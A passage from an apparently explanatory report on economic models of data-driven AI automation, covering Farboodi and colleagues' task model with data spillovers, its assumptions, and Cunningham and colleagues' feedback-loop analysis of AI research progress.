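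Farboodi and colleagues first assume that data about one task are useless for every other. The economy then becomes fully automated in the long run if

σ ≤ 1/η

If σ is larger, automation may stop short of that. With η at 0.2, the dividing line is 5.

Suppose machines already process both claims and invoices and can use data about each equally well, but there is 100 times as much data about claims. If productivity is proportional to data raised to the power 0.2, machines are 100^0.2, or about 2.5, times as productive at claims as at invoices. Buyers respond to the lower price of claims processing, so the output of claims relative to invoices is about 2.5^σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks.

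When σ is 0.5, the economy produces 1.6 times as many claims as invoices, and so 1.6 times as much new claims data. The existing stock of claims data was 100 times as large as that of invoice data, so the relative gap shrinks. In the long run, machines' productivity grows at comparable rates across all tasks, while people's productivity stays fixed in the model, so machines eventually become cheaper than people at every task.

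With σ at 5.5, buyers switch so readily to whatever is cheap that the economy produces 158 times as many claims as invoices. Claims already have 100 times as much data as invoices and now gain new data at an even higher ratio, so the gap widens without limit. Claims also take up a growing share of the model's fixed stock of machines, which raises the price of machine time relative to wages. People can then keep some tasks permanently, or even take back others. For this to happen, tasks must also differ enough in how well machines can use their data. If all tasks were identical from the start, they would all progress together.

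The case of full automation seems more plausible for the economy as a whole. Because η is below 1, the dividing line for σ is always above 1, so tasks that are complements (σ below 1) fall on the full-automation side. Davidson's best guess for how strongly unautomated tasks hold back output corresponds to a σ of about 0.67. Narrow tasks, such as two ways of advertising the same product, can be closer substitutes than that, but few people would say the same of nursing and accounting.

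The long run can be extremely long, however. When σ is below 1/η, the share of tasks that people still do eventually shrinks in proportion to

*t*^(−η/(1−η))

where *t* is time. With η at 0.2 the exponent is −0.25, so halving the share takes 16 times as long as the economy has already been going. If people did 4 per cent of tasks after ten years of this phase, they would still do 2 per cent after 160. With η at 0.5, halving would only require twice the time. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people do them more cheaply.

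This slowdown may matter little in practice if it starts late. An economy with a large initial stock of data automates at a roughly steady rate at first. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the slowdown becomes visible only once machines do about 95 per cent of tasks.

### Spillovers between tasks

Farboodi and colleagues then allow data about one task to help with others, which is their version of transfer. The data that count for task *i* become a weighted sum over all tasks:

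effective data for *i* = *W*ᵢ₁*D*₁ + *W*ᵢ₂*D*₂ + …

Here *W*ᵢ₁ measures how useful data from task 1 are for task *i*. The economy is *connected* if data from every task help with every other task, directly or through a limited number of intermediate steps, with at least some minimum strength. For example, data from invoices might help with tax returns, and data from tax returns with insurance claims. In a connected economy, all tasks are automated in the long run whatever the values of σ and η, even if tasks are such close substitutes that people would have kept some of them had data not been shared between tasks.

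Suppose that every task's effective data always amount to at least 1 per cent of all the data in the economy. If η is 0.2 and machines can use the data equally well at every task, their productivity at the worst task is at least 0.01^0.2, or about 40 per cent, of their productivity at the best, so no task can fall endlessly behind. As the total stock of data grows, machines improve at all tasks and eventually become cheaper than people at every one.

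In the paper's simulations, stronger data spillovers between tasks raise the level of automation but leave its long-run pace about the same. If data circulate freely among a few tasks but flow only weakly to the rest, the gap in automation between the two groups can last a long time.

Farboodi and colleagues illustrate this with a data-rich core, such as software, and a wider economy that gets little from it. Machines move into the wider economy only when their productivity there reaches a level proportional to

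*P*^((σ−1)/σ)

where *P* is their productivity in the core. If σ is 2, doubling *P* raises the required level by 41 per cent. Buyers want so much of the cheap software that using machines elsewhere becomes less worthwhile. If σ is 0.5, doubling *P* halves the required level, because the core needs fewer machines to meet demand and the others are free for other work. Rapid progress in programming could therefore delay the automation of other fields or bring it forward, depending on how easily software replaces their output.

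The evidence on transfer only partly fits a connected economy, because training on one subject sometimes lowers scores on others and the model allows no negative weights. The model also treats data as a quantity, so even a tiny weight is enough if there is enough data. That is reasonable for a skill such as checking a supplier's bank details, but for the wholesaler's rebate, other firms' records should have a weight of zero.

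### What the model assumes about data

The model's most important assumption is that data arise from production alone. But the wholesaler's useful data hardly grow, however many invoices it processes, unless somebody records the reasons for the two employees' decisions. The model also omits the delay before feedback arrives, so a lender learns from a loan immediately after making it.

Developers can also produce data without doing the work for customers, through practice in copied software, self-play and tasks written by experts. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies hire lawyers and doctors to create training material, but think this may be a "cold start" problem that ends once machines can do a task at all. They sketch a version of their model in which machines produce nothing until data pass a minimum, which rises steeply with the difficulty of the task. With η at 0.2,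 a task with twice the fixed hurdle needs 32 times as much data before machines can start. But much of the data developers now buy is for tasks that models can already do, though badly, so purchased data seem to do more than get machines started.

The model also lets every producer use all data for free. If 500 insurers of equal size each kept their claims to themselves, each could use only a 500th of the total, and machines would be about 3.5 times less productive than if the insurers shared (with η at 0.2). Even with free sharing, firms would not gather the right mix of data, because no firm considers how its records benefit others. In the version without spillovers, Farboodi and colleagues find that when σ is below 1/η, a planner would at first send more machines to data-poor tasks than the market does, giving up some output to build up the scarcest data sooner.

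In the model, data never go out of date and the list of tasks is fixed. In reality, tax rules change and new kinds of work appear. The paper's conclusion suggests that people would keep a temporary advantage in new tasks because they learn from fewer examples. How long the advantage lasted would depend on how quickly new tasks appeared and how much data carried over from old ones.

The proof of full automation also requires productivity to grow without limit as data accumulate. Farboodi and colleagues derive their productivity formula from the scaling laws for language models by treating productivity as the reciprocal of the loss, an assumption they call substantial. They leave out the constant in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that represents the loss even an ideal predictor would have. With that constant, productivity would level off. They reply to such concerns that what matters is the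 cost of machine work, which cheaper machines would reduce even if productivity stopped rising.

The slow tail depends on the stock of machines staying fixed, but the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). When Farboodi and colleagues let households save and invest in more machines, the economy becomes fully automated by a finite date, and output grows without limit as that date approaches. This version assumes that all tasks are identical, so it leaves out the differences in data that caused the slow tail. It also stops being realistic as output approaches infinity. Still, the contrast with the fixed-stock version suggests that growth in compute could greatly shorten the tail, provided that useful data keep accumulating for the remaining tasks.

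### Data in models of AI research

Other recent forecasting models focus on how AI feeds back into its own development. Epoch AI's *GATE* extends Davidson's approach by tracking the flow of money. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of the paper, Greenblatt credits it with a better account of how earnings from automation pay for more chip factories. *GATE*'s formula for the share of tasks that AI can automate has no term for data.

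Cunningham and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *Data-Driven Automation*, do include data. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. They represent AI development as a network in which each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. A feedback loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. Under some simplifying assumptions, progress accelerates by itself if the loops' strengths add up to more than 1.

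In one feedback loop, more capable AI raises a company's revenue or the whole economy's output, the extra activity produces or pays for more data, and the data make AI more capable. Suppose a 10 per cent rise in capability brings 5 per cent more revenue and 5 per cent more data, and the extra data raise capability by 1 per cent. The loop then has a strength of 0.1. It could not sustain acceleration alone, but it would add to the loops that run through algorithms and chips.

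A shortage of data can also weaken the other loops. Cunningham and colleagues cite some economists and AI researchers who expect shortages of good data to hold back capabilities, and others who argue that data will not run short because most improvements in algorithms let models learn more from each example. The second argument is strongest for general skills and does not apply to facts that were never recorded.

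The paper also separates *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. AI research might speed up because its results are easy to check, while a lack of data holds back automation in the rest of the economy. AI could then accelerate AI research indefinitely with little effect on the automation of lending or nursing. In that case, a forecast that used progress in AI research to date the automation of all work would be too early for fields with little data.

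The paper's numerical estimate leaves data out. It combines the returns to research, the help that AI gives researchers, and the effect of better algorithms on capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI would need to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and estimate that the actual increase has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. They stress that the estimate is rough and that the 9 per cent figure has probably been rising.

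They could not include data partly because few measurements are available. They found almost no estimates of how much AI companies spend on data, and report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning, which would show how much a model gains from more practice, remain largely unpublished. They ask companies to publish their spending, and suggest that outsiders could estimate part of it from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

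Spending figures would help to estimate elasticities. In standard economics, each input's share of the cost equals its elasticity if a company buys its inputs in the cheapest combination and doubling all of them doubles the output. In the formula *Q* = *C*^0.7 × *D*^0.3, such a company would spend 30 per cent of its budget on data. The critic of Mechanize's estimate expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning, which implies exponents of about 0.91 for compute and 0.09 for data. A developer could then make up for a tenfold shortage of data with only 1.26 times the compute, or about five weeks of growth in compute.

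That figure is probably too optimistic. Good environments are in short supply, so developers might spend more on them if more were available. Spending shares also help predict only the effects of small changes to today's mix of inputs, and a cheap input can still be essential. A low share therefore suggests that compute can make up for small shortages of data, but it gives little information about domains that have almost none.

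The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tracks several limitations of current systems instead of setting a single threshold. One of these limitations is performance on tasks that are hard to verify. The institute concludes that AI needs further progress on all of them before it can reliably automate most cognitive work. This is close to the required-input formula, in which the slowest input sets the date, although the institute does not estimate how many years progress on each limitation will take.

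A developer could measure the exponents more directly by training one model on different numbers of tasks from a single domain, then repeating the runs with different amounts of compute. If ten times the tasks raised the score as much as 2.7 times the compute, the exponents would be about 0.3 and 0.7. If extra compute stopped helping while extra tasks still did, the required-input formula would fit better. Wang and colleagues did part of this for computer use by varying the number of training tasks. A forecast for the whole economy would need similar results for domains such as lending and contract law, where tasks are harder to write and outcomes take longer to arrive.
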